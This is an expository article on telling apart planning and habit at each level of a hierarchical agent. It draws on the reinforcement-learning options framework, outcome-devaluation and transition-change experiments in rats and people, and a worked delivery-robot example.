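# Diagnosing planning separately at each level of a hierarchical agent

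## Skills, skill models and planning at two levels

A hierarchical agent, natural or artificial, makes decisions on two timescales. Its upper level chooses a skill, a course of behaviour that lasts several steps and is selected as a unit, such as opening a door or driving to work. Its lower level picks the single actions while that skill runs. Either level may plan, which means predicting what the alternatives would lead to and comparing the results, or it may use stored responses learned from earlier experience, without predicting anything. The two levels need not work in the same way, so a diagnosis has to examine each one separately. The upper level is often harder to diagnose, because an agent that looks only one or two skills ahead can behave almost exactly like one that has only learned which skill to start in which situation.

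Psychologists and neuroscientists ask this question about people and rats, and computer scientists ask it about trained programs. All of them take much of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how agents learn from reward.

### Values, stored or computed

*Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review of research on choice, describes four ingredients of a reinforcement learning problem. States are the situations the agent can be in, and actions are what it can do in each state. Transitions lead from one state to the next and may involve chance. Rewards are numbers for how good or bad a state is at that moment. They depend on the agent's condition as well as on the world, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward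 as possible in the long run.

A value measures that long-run total. V(s) is the reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that. Most treatments also discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. An agent with the right Q for every available action needs nothing else to choose well, since it can take the action with the highest Q.

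That number can come from memory or from a computation. A stored value is an estimate of future reward that the agent has learned from past experience and looks up at the moment of choice. The learning is simple: after each action the agent compares what it got with what it expected, and shifts the estimate a little towards what it got. An agent that plans keeps a model instead, a record of where actions lead and what rewards states carry, and works out the values from it. Researchers call the two methods "model-free" and "model-based". (A further design, the successor representation, stores a prediction of which states will come later and combines it with current rewards.)

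Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) describe the trade-off between using stored values and planning with a model in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Looking up a stored value is fast, but after the environment changes, the agent has to relearn its values through experience. An agent with a model can correct just the entry that is out of date, such as a road that is now closed, and compute new values from the model, but this takes time and effort at every choice.

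"Planning" also has a broader meaning that would make the diagnosis less clear. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines it as producing or improving decisions by computing with a model, whenever the computing happens. That definition includes Dyna, a design from 1990 that Kool and colleagues discuss. A Dyna agent runs simulations in its spare time and stores the resulting values, so when it has to choose, it looks them up without predicting anything. The diagnosis of a level concerns the moment of choice, so a Dyna agent that has finished its simulations counts as running on stored values.

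### What a skill consists of

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills their standard mathematical form. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a problem made of states, actions, transitions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Their technical term for a skill is "option", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent text, still ranks their framework as the most widely used one for actions that extend over time. A skill in this framework has three parts:

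- an initiation set I, the states in which the skill may start;
- an internal policy π, which picks the single actions while the skill runs;
- a termination rule β, which gives for each state the probability that the skill ends on arrival there.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a skill for opening doors. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door is open. Their second example, a robot that docks with its battery charger, shows why the start condition and termination rule are useful. If the skill can start only when the charger is in sight, and ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger, the docking policy doesn't have to cover the rest of the building.

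A skill has an internal policy that chooses each action based on the current state, so a hand that misses the knob can try again. An action sequence, by contrast, is a fixed series of actions that the agent runs to the end regardless of what happens along the way. A single action counts as a skill that lasts one step, so an upper level can choose among both skills and single actions.

In the basic version of the framework, the upper level chooses a skill, hands over control, and makes no new choice until the skill ends. The skill boundary is the pair of points where a skill starts and ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still uses this arrangement, with a chosen skill keeping control until its own termination condition is met. Sutton and colleagues also consider an agent that compares, at every step, the value of continuing the skill with the value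 of switching, and interrupts the skill when switching looks better. Testers need to know which kind of agent they have, because a change of course partway through a skill would come from the lower level in the basic kind, but might come from the upper level in an agent that interrupts.

In the 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses only among skills and runs each to its end, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which each "action" takes a variable amount of time. The methods for learning and planning with single actions therefore carry over to skills. The distinction between stored values and planning carries over too, so one can study the upper level alone and ask whether it plans.

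The three-part definition leaves that question open. It specifies which actions the policy π selects in each state. Similarly, a policy over skills, which Sutton and colleagues write as μ, gives the probability of choosing each skill in each state. An agent could make either set of choices by lookup or by computation.

### The skill model and the planning equation

To plan with skills, an agent needs skill models. A skill model is a stored prediction of where a skill will end, how long it will take and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, give the example of buying cinema tickets online. The skill model might contain a 95% chance of getting the tickets, a 3% chance that the show has sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs. It might also contain the usual time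 to each result and how pleasant the procedure tends to be, but it does not specify which buttons to click.

With such a model the agent can compute the value of starting skill o in state s:

Q(s,o) = R(s,o) + Σ P(s'|s,o) V(s')

R(s,o) is the reward that the agent expects to collect while the skill runs. The sum covers every state s' in which the skill might end, with each state weighted by P(s'|s,o). V(s') is the value of being in s' before the agent makes its next choice. The value of a skill is therefore the expected reward while it runs plus the weighted average value of the states in which it may end.

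Sutton and colleagues include the discount in the weight P, so P is a plain probability only when there is no discounting. They take the probability that the skill ends in s' after exactly k steps, multiply it by γ to the power k, and sum over all k. For example, if a skill always ends at a certain doorway, half the time after three steps and half the time after five, and γ is 0.9, then P for the doorway is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.66. The skill is certain to reach the doorway, but the delay reduces the weight on the doorway's value to about two thirds. The equation therefore needs no separate term for duration. R also includes discounting, so rewards late in the skill count for less than early ones.

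The agent can get the remaining quantity, V(s'), in two ways. It can look up a stored value, or it can apply the same equation to every skill available in s' and take the highest result. It can repeat this calculation for the states after that. Its lookahead depth is the number of successive skills it simulates before using stored values.

Sutton and colleagues show the benefit of the equation in a small simulated world of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the agent eight skills, each for walking from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits, and a correct model of each skill. The goal was one of the hallways. Planning with single actions spread correct values outwards from the goal by one cell per round of computation, and after two rounds most of the cells still had a value of zero. Planning with the skills spread values one room at a time and found the best choice in every cell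 within two rounds. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the agent had to plan with single actions as well, because every skill ends at a hallway. An agent that plans only with skills finds the best plan its skills allow, which may be worse than the best possible plan.

There is a second way to arrive at the same numbers, and the whole difficulty of diagnosis starts with it. An agent with no skill models can keep a stored value for each skill in each state and correct it whenever a skill ends:

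new Q(s,o) = old Q(s,o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s',o') − old Q(s,o) ]

Here r is the discounted reward that the skill collected, k is the number of steps it took, s' is the state where it ended, and max Q(s',o') is the highest stored value among the skills available there. The part in square brackets is the error in the old estimate, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error that each update corrects. Sutton and colleagues note that under fairly ordinary conditions the stored values converge to the optimal values, the same ones that planning with correct models produces. Once the agent has them, it can always choose the best skill without a model.

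### Jumping over a skill or stepping through it

Botvinick and Weinstein distinguish two ways an agent can predict the result of a skill. An agent that only has a model of single actions has to simulate the skill action by action until it ends. An agent with skill models can predict where the skill will end directly from where it starts. Botvinick and Weinstein call this second method "saltatory", from the Latin for jumping.

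Botvinick and Weinstein compared three simulated planners on a version of the four-rooms problem. The first could consider only single actions. The second could also try out skills for reaching the doorways, but had to imagine every step inside them. It found a good route far sooner than the first, because the skills steered its search towards doorways. The third also had skill models, which let it imagine a whole skill as one move, and it needed even fewer imagined moves. Botvinick and Weinstein then added a 10% chance, at each imagined move, that the planner would lose its place and the attempt would end. Under this handicap, being able to imagine a skill as one move could decide whether planning worked at all. In another of their examples, a goal is seven actions away and two skills cover the distance. At a 10% risk per move, a planner would get through seven imagined moves without a slip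 about 48% of the time, and through two imagined moves 81% of the time.

Predicting a skill's outcome directly can also work when predicting each step is impossible. Botvinick and Weinstein point out that a chess player may have a good idea of the chance of beating a certain opponent without being able to predict that opponent's moves. Similarly, someone planning an evening can count on having a plate of cooked pasta without mentally tracking whether the tap is running or the water has boiled.

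The savings depend on the skills. In *Toward Discovering Options That Achieve Faster Planning*, Wan and Sutton (2022) tie the amount of computation to the number of skills that a good solution uses in sequence and the number that the agent has to consider at each choice. A large repertoire can reduce the first number but increase the second. Sutton and colleagues had already warned that using temporal abstraction indiscriminately can increase the computation that planning requires.

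Both kinds of planner choose a skill by predicting its result. The stepping planner has information about what happens inside the skill, while the jumping planner has only a stored summary, which can go out of date. Here, "planner over skills" means an upper level of the jumping kind, which uses skill models to predict and compare results when it chooses. A "reactive selector" is an upper level that maps the present situation to a skill without predicting the result.

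### Four combinations

Each of the two levels can either plan or use stored responses, so there are four possible agents. Two of them use the same method at both levels. Sutton and colleagues describe a traveller who weighs the benefits of a journey against its expense, then chooses between flying and driving, and thinks ahead at every stage, down to phoning for a taxi. This traveller plans at both levels. Kool and colleagues describe a commuter who leaves work and takes the usual road home out of long practice. If the commuter also goes home at that hour out of habit, both levels use stored responses.

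The third agent plans at the upper level and has a stored lower level. Botvinick and Weinstein trace this idea to William James, who thought that we deliberate only now and then, mostly to launch habitual sequences. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) propose a modern version, in which a planning process selects among single actions and habitual action sequences to reach a goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell a story that illustrates the resulting behaviour. A professor walks to his office building and tries to enter through the doorway he has used for years, although he knows that it recently closed for renovation. He turns towards an open doorway only when he notices the mistake. If he chose the office that morning after comparing it with a day in the library, he planned his destination but not his walk to the closed doorway.

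The fourth agent reverses this arrangement, choosing its goals by habit and planning how to reach them. Kool and colleagues describe an experienced journalist who pursues much the same goals in much the same order each working day: find out what has happened, consult the editor, obtain interviews, write a draft. The journalist can pick the next goal from stored values, because obtaining interviews was worthwhile yesterday and will be worthwhile today. But the journalist has to plan afresh how to get each interview, since reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a political dissident. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, argue that this division of labour makes sense for any agent with limited time. They say that planning all the way through a realistic task takes too long, and that habit can quickly narrow down the goals worth planning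 for.

A single verdict on whether someone plans fits the traveller and the commuter, but either verdict is misleading for the professor and the journalist. Saying that the professor plans suggests that he will head straight for an open entrance, but he goes to the closed one first. Saying that he does not plan suggests that he would have set out for the office even if he had known that the whole building was shut, which he very likely wouldn't have. Saying that the journalist does not plan overlooks the resourcefulness in getting the interview, while saying that the journalist plans suggests that the journalist would drop the interview as soon as it became pointless, which someone who chooses goals by habit may fail to do.

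A compromise score that rates both people as half planners is no better, because it gives the same score to two people who fail in opposite circumstances. In an agent with two levels, planning can control one level while habit controls the other. Much of the research on planning and habit treats them as rivals, so it is understandable to want a single score. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes these accounts as holding that the two processes compete and that some form of arbitration settles which one controls behaviour.

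### A delivery robot

As an example of planning at the upper level, a delivery robot stands in a hall and has two skills, "go to A" and "go to B". Each skill reaches the room in its name with probability 0.9 and ends in the other room with probability 0.1. In either room the robot can then run one more skill, "collect", which yields parcel X, worth 10, in room A and parcel Y, worth 6, in room B. Driving carries no reward or penalty and there is no discounting, so R is zero for both driving skills and P is the plain probability of ending in each room.

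Suppose first that the upper level is a planner over skills. It has a model of each skill, and it works out that room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 6, because those are the results of collecting there. The planning equation then gives

Q(hall, go to A) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6

Q(hall, go to B) = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4

and the robot sets off for room A.

Now suppose that the upper level is a reactive selector, which has no skill models and learns by the correction rule. Its stored value for "go to A" starts at zero, α is 0.1, and it already has the right stored values for collecting in the two rooms. The first trip that ends in room A moves the stored value from 0 to 1, and a second moves it to 1.9. The value keeps rising on average until the upward and downward corrections balance. If the stored value is q, the error is 10 − q on nine trips in ten and 6 − q on the other, so the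 average error is zero when q is 9.6. By the same reasoning, the stored value of "go to B" settles around 6.4. With enough practice, the reactive selector also sets off for room A whenever it takes the skill with the higher value.

The two robots now make the same first choice, end up in the wrong room equally often and bring back parcels worth 9.6 on average. The values behind their choices also agree. Watching another thousand deliveries would not help tell them apart, since more practice only brings the reactive selector's values closer to the planner's. A simpler robot with no stored values and only the rule "in the hall, go to A" would behave the same way. This behaviour also doesn't show whether the lower level plans. The robot may steer down the corridor by planning or by stored responses, and the upper level's calculations are the same as long as the chances stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

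Timing is weak evidence here of whether the agent is planning or looking something up. Planning usually takes longer, but comparing two skills, each with two possible endings, takes so little computation that a slow lookup could easily take longer than a fast plan.

The robots differ in how they store their knowledge. The planner stores the chances of reaching each room separately from the value of each parcel, and combines them when it has to choose. The reactive selector, standing in the hall, looks up two stored products, 9.6 and 6.4, without recomputing them. To tell the two robots apart, an experimenter has to change either a parcel's value or where a skill leads, then watch the robot's first choice before it can practise again.

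## Changing what an outcome is worth

Experimenters usually lower an outcome's worth rather than raise it, a procedure psychologists call outcome devaluation. The agent first learns an action that earns a reward. Then, in a different setting, the experimenter makes the reward less valuable to the agent. Finally, the agent gets a chance to repeat the action. If it holds back without first trying the action again, it has probably worked out that the action leads to an outcome that is now worth less to it.

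### Train, devalue, test

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) describes the usual experiment, in which an animal first learns two actions that earn two different foods. One food is then devalued, and the other serves as a comparison. A rat that has just eaten a large meal may press any lever less, so the result that matters is a drop specific to the action that earns the devalued food. With only one action, the comparison has to come from a second group of animals whose food keeps its value.

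The experimenter then lowers the worth of one food while the levers are out of reach. One common method is to let the animal eat its fill. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, each rat spent an hour in a feeding cage with 15 grams of either grain pellets or sucrose pellets. The other common method is taste aversion, in which the rat eats the food and gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The levers have to be absent because a reactive selector also learns from results. If pressing produced food that now disgusted the rat, the ordinary correction rule would lower the stored value of pressing, and both kinds of agent would soon stop. In the feeding cage the rat learns only about the food, so the stored value of pressing doesn't change.

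During the test, the levers return but pressing them delivers no food, a condition known as extinction. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that delivering the food would allow new learning. *Hierarchical Action Control* reports that extensively trained rats that ignore devaluation in extinction adjust rapidly once their presses deliver the devalued food. Some learning still happens in extinction, because unrewarded presses lower stored values, and pressing declines in every group as the test goes on. The evidence is therefore the difference in pressing between the devalued and non-devalued food, and the earliest choices are the least affected by this learning.

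Whether the food really lost its worth also matters. After the test, the experimenters in the thalamocortical study offered the rats both foods again and measured how much of each they ate. This check has turned out to be critical in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that participants trained for three days kept pressing a key for a food they had eaten to excess, while participants trained for one day pressed less. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference. In two of them, most participants ignored the devaluation even after one day of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly.

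Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced it with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most of their 107 participants adjusted, and the amount of training made no difference. People tended to persist when the devaluation had worked poorly on them or when they had misunderstood the instructions. A reanalysis of the data from the two earlier studies showed the same dependence. A drop in a group's average pleasantness rating is therefore not enough to conclude that any one member who persists is acting out of habit. Habits of this kind are hard to produce in people anyway, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce them by repetition.

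A change in an agent's choice after devaluation is evidence of planning, but the absence of a change doesn't rule planning out. *Hierarchical Action Control* points out that an agent that keeps making the same choice might be confused or forgetful, or have trouble combining what it believes about outcomes with what it wants.

### Predictions for choosing a skill and for carrying it out

To devalue parcel X for the delivery robot, an experimenter could hand it a few X parcels at the loading dock and give it no reward for them, without letting it drive anywhere. Parcel X is now worth 0 and parcel Y is still worth 6. Suppose the upper level is a full planner, one that simulates both the drive and the collecting that follows. Room A is now worth 0 to it, and the planning equation gives

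Q(hall, go to A) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6

Q(hall, go to B) = 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4

so the robot switches to "go to B" on its next trip. The reactive selector still has its stored values of 9.6 and 6.4 and sets off for room A. (So does a planner that simulates only the drive and then looks up an old stored value of 10 for room A, which is why lookahead depth needs tests of its own.)

The measure for the upper level is the change in the probability of choosing the skill:

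change in choice = P(go to A | hall) after − P(go to A | hall) before

Real agents rarely pick the better skill every time. Suppose the robot chooses "go to A" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/2)), where d is the value of "go to A" minus the value of "go to B". For the planner, d falls from 3.2 to −4.8, so the probability drops from about 0.83 to 0.08, a change of −0.75. The reactive selector's probability does not change. Animals' behaviour drifts during extinction, so the experimenter should subtract the change in a comparison group.

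The planner still runs "go to A" on about 8 trips in 100, and those trips are the evidence about the lower level. A skill with a fixed internal policy should produce the same actions as before, because the policy depends on the current state and parcel X plays no part in it. The measure compares the actions in each state s that the robot passes through while skill o is running:

change in execution at s = ½ Σ |P(a|s,o) after − P(a|s,o) before|

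The sum runs over the available actions, and the factor of ½ scales the result to lie between 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for behaviour with no overlap. If the robot used to turn left at a fork on 80% of its "go to A" runs and now does so on 50%, the change is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

P(a|s,o) must be conditioned on both s and o. A tester who just counted left and right turns would find a large change in the planner, but only because it now spends most of its time driving to the other room. Percentages from a few runs will rarely match the old ones exactly, so the score will be above zero by chance. The tester should check how large it gets between two batches of runs from before the devaluation. If the agent has almost stopped choosing the skill, the tester can remove the alternative on some trips to collect more runs.

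A lower level that plans its route can also score near zero. If it is heading to room A, its destination stays the same after parcel X loses its worth, so it should take the same route. To find out whether it plans, the experimenter has to devalue something on the way. Suppose the robot has learned to take the longer of two corridors because it has a charging strip, and the experimenter then fills the robot's battery at the dock for the first time. A lower level that plans can take the shorter corridor on the next run, while one that relies on stored responses will keep taking the longer corridor until it learns otherwise.

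### When the actions inside a skill change

Sometimes devaluing the outcome does change the actions inside a skill, possibly because the skill takes the goal as an input. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) describes a skill hierarchy built on values that depend on the goal g, written V(s,g) instead of V(s). A robot might have a single "fetch" skill that takes the name of a parcel as input. After the devaluation, the upper level passes "Y" instead of "X", and the lower level looks up a different set of stored responses. The actions change completely, even though no planning has happened below the upper level.

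The lower level may also be planning, taking into account what happens after the skill ends. If so, it might slow down or turn back on the way to a room that holds nothing of value. To distinguish this from a skill that takes a goal as input, the experimenter can keep the goal fixed and change the value of something along the route, as with the charging strip. If the skill only uses stored responses to each goal, its behavior should not change.

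The remaining possibility is that the experimenter drew the skill boundaries in the wrong place. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*, rats pressed the lever less after devaluation, but a press was more likely than before to lead to an approach to the food cup. If "press" is the skill, devaluation seems to have changed what the rat does while carrying it out. That change would be odd, since the rat is more likely to check for food after a press even though it wants the food less. *Hierarchical Action Control* offers a simpler account, in which the rats had two units of behaviour, a press on its own and a fused press-and-approach, and the fused one was less sensitive to devaluation.

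Suppose that 50 of 100 presses come from the fused unit and always lead to an approach, while the other 50 are single presses and never do. Devaluation removes 10 of the fused presses and 40 of the single ones. The share of presses that lead to an approach rises from 50% to 80% because the agent's choice between the units has changed. This can look like a change in execution, even though both units run exactly as they did before.

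### A reward inside the skill

Misplaced boundaries can also hide planning altogether. Suppose that long practice has fused driving and collecting into one skill, "go to A, then collect". Its skill model contains the average reward from past runs, 9.6, and predicts that the skill ends with the delivery finished and nothing more to gain. The planning equation gives

Q(hall, go to A then collect) = 9.6 + 0 = 9.6

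Parcel X becomes worthless. The planner evaluates both of its fused skills again, gets the same values as before, 9.6 and 6.4, and sets off for room A, although the correct value of going there is now 0.6. The upper level is still a planner over skills, but its change in choice is zero, so it looks just like a reactive selector.

Dezfouli and colleagues call this a planning mistake, and describe outcomes within the boundaries of a sequence as "invisible to the high-level planner". The mistake lasts until the robot has run the skill enough times to correct the model. If each run removes a tenth of the error, the stored reward for room A will average 6.5 after four runs and 5.9 after five, so the robot will make about five wasted trips before the figure falls below the 6.4 for room B. An experimenter who tests in extinction, or who records only the first choice, will not see the correction.

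Whether this happens depends on which part of the skill model contains the parcel's worth. The planner re-evaluates the predicted end state each time but uses the stored reward unchanged.

A model of the same fused skill could instead predict an end state of "holding parcel X" with probability 0.9 and "holding parcel Y" with probability 0.1, with no reward before that point. Once the robot knows that X is worthless, it computes the skill's value as 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 and switches to room B on the first trip. The skill and the planning method are the same as before, but the model no longer adds the parcel's worth into a total before the planner uses it.

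Designers have reasons to accept a stored reward total. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favours skills that collect a lot of reward while they run, and assumes that skill models will normally be accurate and stable while the values of states are still changing. That seems reasonable for an agent that is still learning about a fixed world. Devaluing a reward inside a skill breaks this assumption because it makes the skill model wrong, and the agent can find this out only by running the skill.

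A tester who suspects a hidden reward can devalue something that the agent receives only after the skill has ended. A planner over skills should then change its choice, while a reactive selector still won't. *Hierarchical Action Control* similarly predicts that devaluing the outcome of a whole sequence can make an animal perform the sequence less often, but that devaluing an outcome inside the sequence's boundaries cannot. The tester can look up these boundaries in a robot's program but has to infer a rat's from its behaviour.

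### Twenty overtrained rats

The standard finding about overtraining looks like habit. Dezfouli and Balleine (2012), in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose solution, then let them fill up on either sucrose or ordinary chow. Rats that had earned 120 sucrose deliveries in training pressed less when full of sucrose than when full of chow. Rats that had earned 360 pressed the same amount in either case. On the usual reading, the extra training had shifted control to stored values.

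Dezfouli and Balleine argue that the extra training fused actions instead. A trained rat presses the lever, enters the magazine (the recess where the sucrose arrives), drinks, and presses again. Once "enter the magazine, then press" has become one unit, the sucrose arrives in the middle of it, where devaluation cannot affect the choice.

Their theory also predicts when such a unit should split into separate actions. Running two actions as a sequence saves the time needed to choose the second one. If this saves τ seconds and the animal is earning reward at an average rate of R̄ per second, the time saved is worth R̄τ. But the sequence also loses some reward on average, because the second action is sometimes wrong for the situation. Fusing the actions is worthwhile as long as R̄τ is greater than this average loss. Suppose the sequence saves 0.4 seconds, the rat earns 0.5 units of reward per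 second, and the average loss is 0.1 units. The time saved is then worth 0.2 units, so the rat does better to keep the actions fused. If the earning rate drops to 0.2, the time saved is worth only 0.08 units, and the rat does better to choose each action separately. In extinction the rate falls towards zero, so an overtrained rat should become sensitive to devaluation during the test itself.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 with 20 rats. Each rat pressed a lever to earn about 450 deliveries of sucrose solution, at first for every press and later at random intervals averaging up to 60 seconds. The rats then had 30 minutes of free access to sucrose on each of three days. On those days, half received lithium chloride and half received harmless saline. The next day, all 20 rats could press the lever for ten minutes but received no sucrose.

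In the first five minutes, the two groups pressed about equally often (p = 0.91). In the last five minutes, the rats with the taste aversion pressed less than the others (p = 0.016). The effect of devaluation differed significantly between the two halves (p = 0.026). This direct comparison was needed because a significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other would not by themselves establish a change.

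Dezfouli and colleagues take the late effect as a sign that the sequences had broken down and that the rats were evaluating single presses again. The result is hard to explain if the rats had only stored values. Neither group received sucrose during the test, so pressing had the same consequences for both, and ordinary correction of those values would not have made the groups diverge. The poisoned rats must have had the information about the sucrose all along and begun to use it only after several minutes.

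Why the rats began to use it is less clear. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the absence of sucrose might have made the chamber seem like a different situation or the environment seem more changeable, and that either could restore planning without any sequence breaking up. They recorded presses and magazine entries, but only presumed that the sequences broke up. The early result is also weak evidence of true insensitivity, because each group had only ten rats and there were no moderately trained rats for comparison.

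The sequence account also predicts that rats using two levers will stay sensitive to devaluation, however long they train, if the correct lever varies from one reward to the next. In that case "enter the magazine" has no fixed successor, so no unit forms across the sucrose. Dezfouli and colleagues say that earlier findings support this prediction, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* likewise notes that many studies found no habits even after extensive training. But the rival account, in which stored values compete with planning, can also explain the two-lever result. It holds that a choice between two actions of similar and shifting value keeps the animal uncertain, and that uncertainty keeps it planning. The accounts' predictions differ only in a stable environment, where the sequence account still predicts sensitivity but the rival account no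 longer has uncertainty to keep the animal planning.

### Sequences with a marked end

The sequences in these experiments are conjectured, but other researchers have trained sequences deliberately, so they know which outcome goes with the whole sequence. Ostlund, Winterbauer and Balleine (2009) reported evidence that rats chunk actions while their behavior is still goal-directed. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, object that such tasks let the animals press freely and reward many different sequences, which may keep any one sequence from becoming automatic.

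Garr and Delamater gave rats two levers and rewarded only a left press followed by a right press. One group trained for 20 days and the other for 60. Before each test, the rats ate their fill of either the pellets they had been earning or a different kind. Dezfouli and Balleine's 2013 account predicts that devaluing the earned pellets this way should make the rats start the sequence less often, but that once they start, they should finish it as fast as ever, because the pellet comes after the sequence.

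As predicted, both groups performed fewer left-right sequences when they were full of the pellets that the sequence earned, even after 60 days. The timing fitted the prediction less well. Devaluation made the 20-day rats slower to start the sequence but had no reliable effect on how fast they finished it. In the 60-day rats, it slowed the finish and had no reliable effect on the start. Garr and Delamater conclude that control by the goal moves from the start of a sequence to its end with practice, but they tested each group separately and did not test whether the groups differed, so the data do not establish this shift. The slower finish in the 60-day rats is still a problem for the idea that the lower level runs a practised sequence without regard to the outcome.

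Other experiments found less sensitivity to devaluation. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats performed sequences of different actions, and their behavior became habitual when the task encouraged automatic performance. *Sequence termination cues drive habits via dopamine-mediated credit assignment* (2025) compared two tasks that each required five lever presses. In one, the lever slid into the chamber to mark the start of the sequence. In the other, it slid out after the fifth press, marking the end and signalling the reward. Only the end signal made the rats chunk their presses more and respond less to devaluation.

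This links chunking to insensitivity, as the sequence account requires, but the reward came after the marked end, where a planner over skills should take it into account. Defenders of the account can reply that the rats had built a longer unit that included the walk to the food. That reply is weak unless someone measures where the unit stops, because they could say the same about almost any sequence that survives devaluation.

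### Chains of seeking and taking

In a response chain, an animal performs one response to seek a reward and another to take it. If it plans from the start of the chain, devaluing the reward should reduce seeking as well as taking. *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance* (1995) applied the same idea to a link in the chain, using pigeons. The birds learned two chains of three links each. The experimenters then presented the final links separately and stopped rewarding one of them. When the full chains returned without any reward, the birds responded in the first link at the same rate whichever final link had lost its reward.

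In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) show why it can be premature to conclude that the early part of a chain of responses runs on stored values. They trained 16 thirsty rats to make a seeking response and then a taking response, using a lever and a hanging chain in either order, and rewarded them with sucrose solution in a single session. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. In extinction the next day, the rats treated immediately made fewer taking responses than the others but just as many seeking responses.

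In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately after the session. The next day, half of them tasted the sucrose again, with the lever and chain removed, and the other half got water. The rats that had tasted the sucrose then made fewer seeking responses in extinction than the others. They had not repeated the action sequence in between, so a stored value for seeking would not have changed. The rats in the first experiment apparently did not reduce their seeking because they had not yet learned that the sucrose now tasted bad. A tester who ran only that experiment would have missed the evidence of planning.

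The taking response fell even though the rats had not tasted the sucrose again, and Balleine and colleagues doubt that this drop reflects the same process. They suggest that rats learn to associate the lever or chain used just before the reward with sucrose, so that seeing it excites them, and that illness removes this excitement directly. If they are right, a rat can make the last response before a reward less often without predicting what that response will bring.

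## Changing where actions and skills lead

Unlike devaluation, which changes only what an outcome is worth, a transition change keeps the parcels' worth the same and changes where an action or a skill leads. The agent has to learn about the change without repeating the choice that the experimenter wants to test. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, do this in a computer version of a maze task by the psychologist Edward Tolman. The simulated agent first learns the shortest path from a starting point to a reward. The experimenter then blocks the path with a barrier and repeatedly places the agent beside it, so that the agent learns it can no longer get through. On its next run from the start, an agent that plans should immediately take the long way round.

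### Three places for the change

Blocking the corridor to room A with boxes changes what happens inside the delivery robot's skill "go to A". A lower level that plans looks for another route. If it finds one, the skill still ends in room A, and the upper level has no reason to change its choice unless the detour is very long. If the lower level runs on stored responses, the skill starts to fail. An upper level that plans over skills should then switch to "go to B", provided its skill model includes the failures.

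A change in where a skill ends does not disturb the drive itself. If builders move a wall so that the last doorway on the route to room A opens into room B, the robot completes its usual drive but finishes in the wrong room. If the lower level plans towards room A, it should pick a different route. If there is no other route, "go to A" is now worth only 6, and a planner over skills whose model includes the new doorway should prefer "go to B" at 6.4. A reactive selector still has a stored value of 9.6 for "go to A". If each trip corrects a tenth of the error, the robot will drive into the wrong room 21 times before that value drops below 6.4.

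The change can also affect only what happens after a skill ends. If someone swaps the parcels between the rooms, both driving skills run and end exactly as before, so the lower level has nothing to correct. If the robot's first choice changes, the upper level must be predicting what happens after the drive.

### An outdated skill model

Suppose that the robot's lower level has only stored responses. They get it past the boxes on half its trips and leave it stranded with no parcel on the other half. "Go to B" uses a different corridor and keeps its value of 6.4. The true value of the blocked skill is

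Q(hall, go to A) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.0

but a skill model from before the change still gives 9.6. The upper level compares this with 6.4, as a planner over skills should, and sends the robot into the boxes.

Over the next few trips, the robot might find a detour, switch to "go to B" at once, switch after some failures, or keep driving into the boxes.

An immediate switch to "go to B" is the most informative result for the upper level. The robot has encountered the boxes only when someone set it down beside them, and it has never started "go to A" in the hall and failed. To choose "go to B" on its first trip, it has to combine what it learned about one spot in the corridor with the fact that "go to A" passes through it. A planner that steps through the skill action by action can do this, but one that jumps straight to the skill's predicted end can do so only if something first rebuilds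 the skill model from the single steps.

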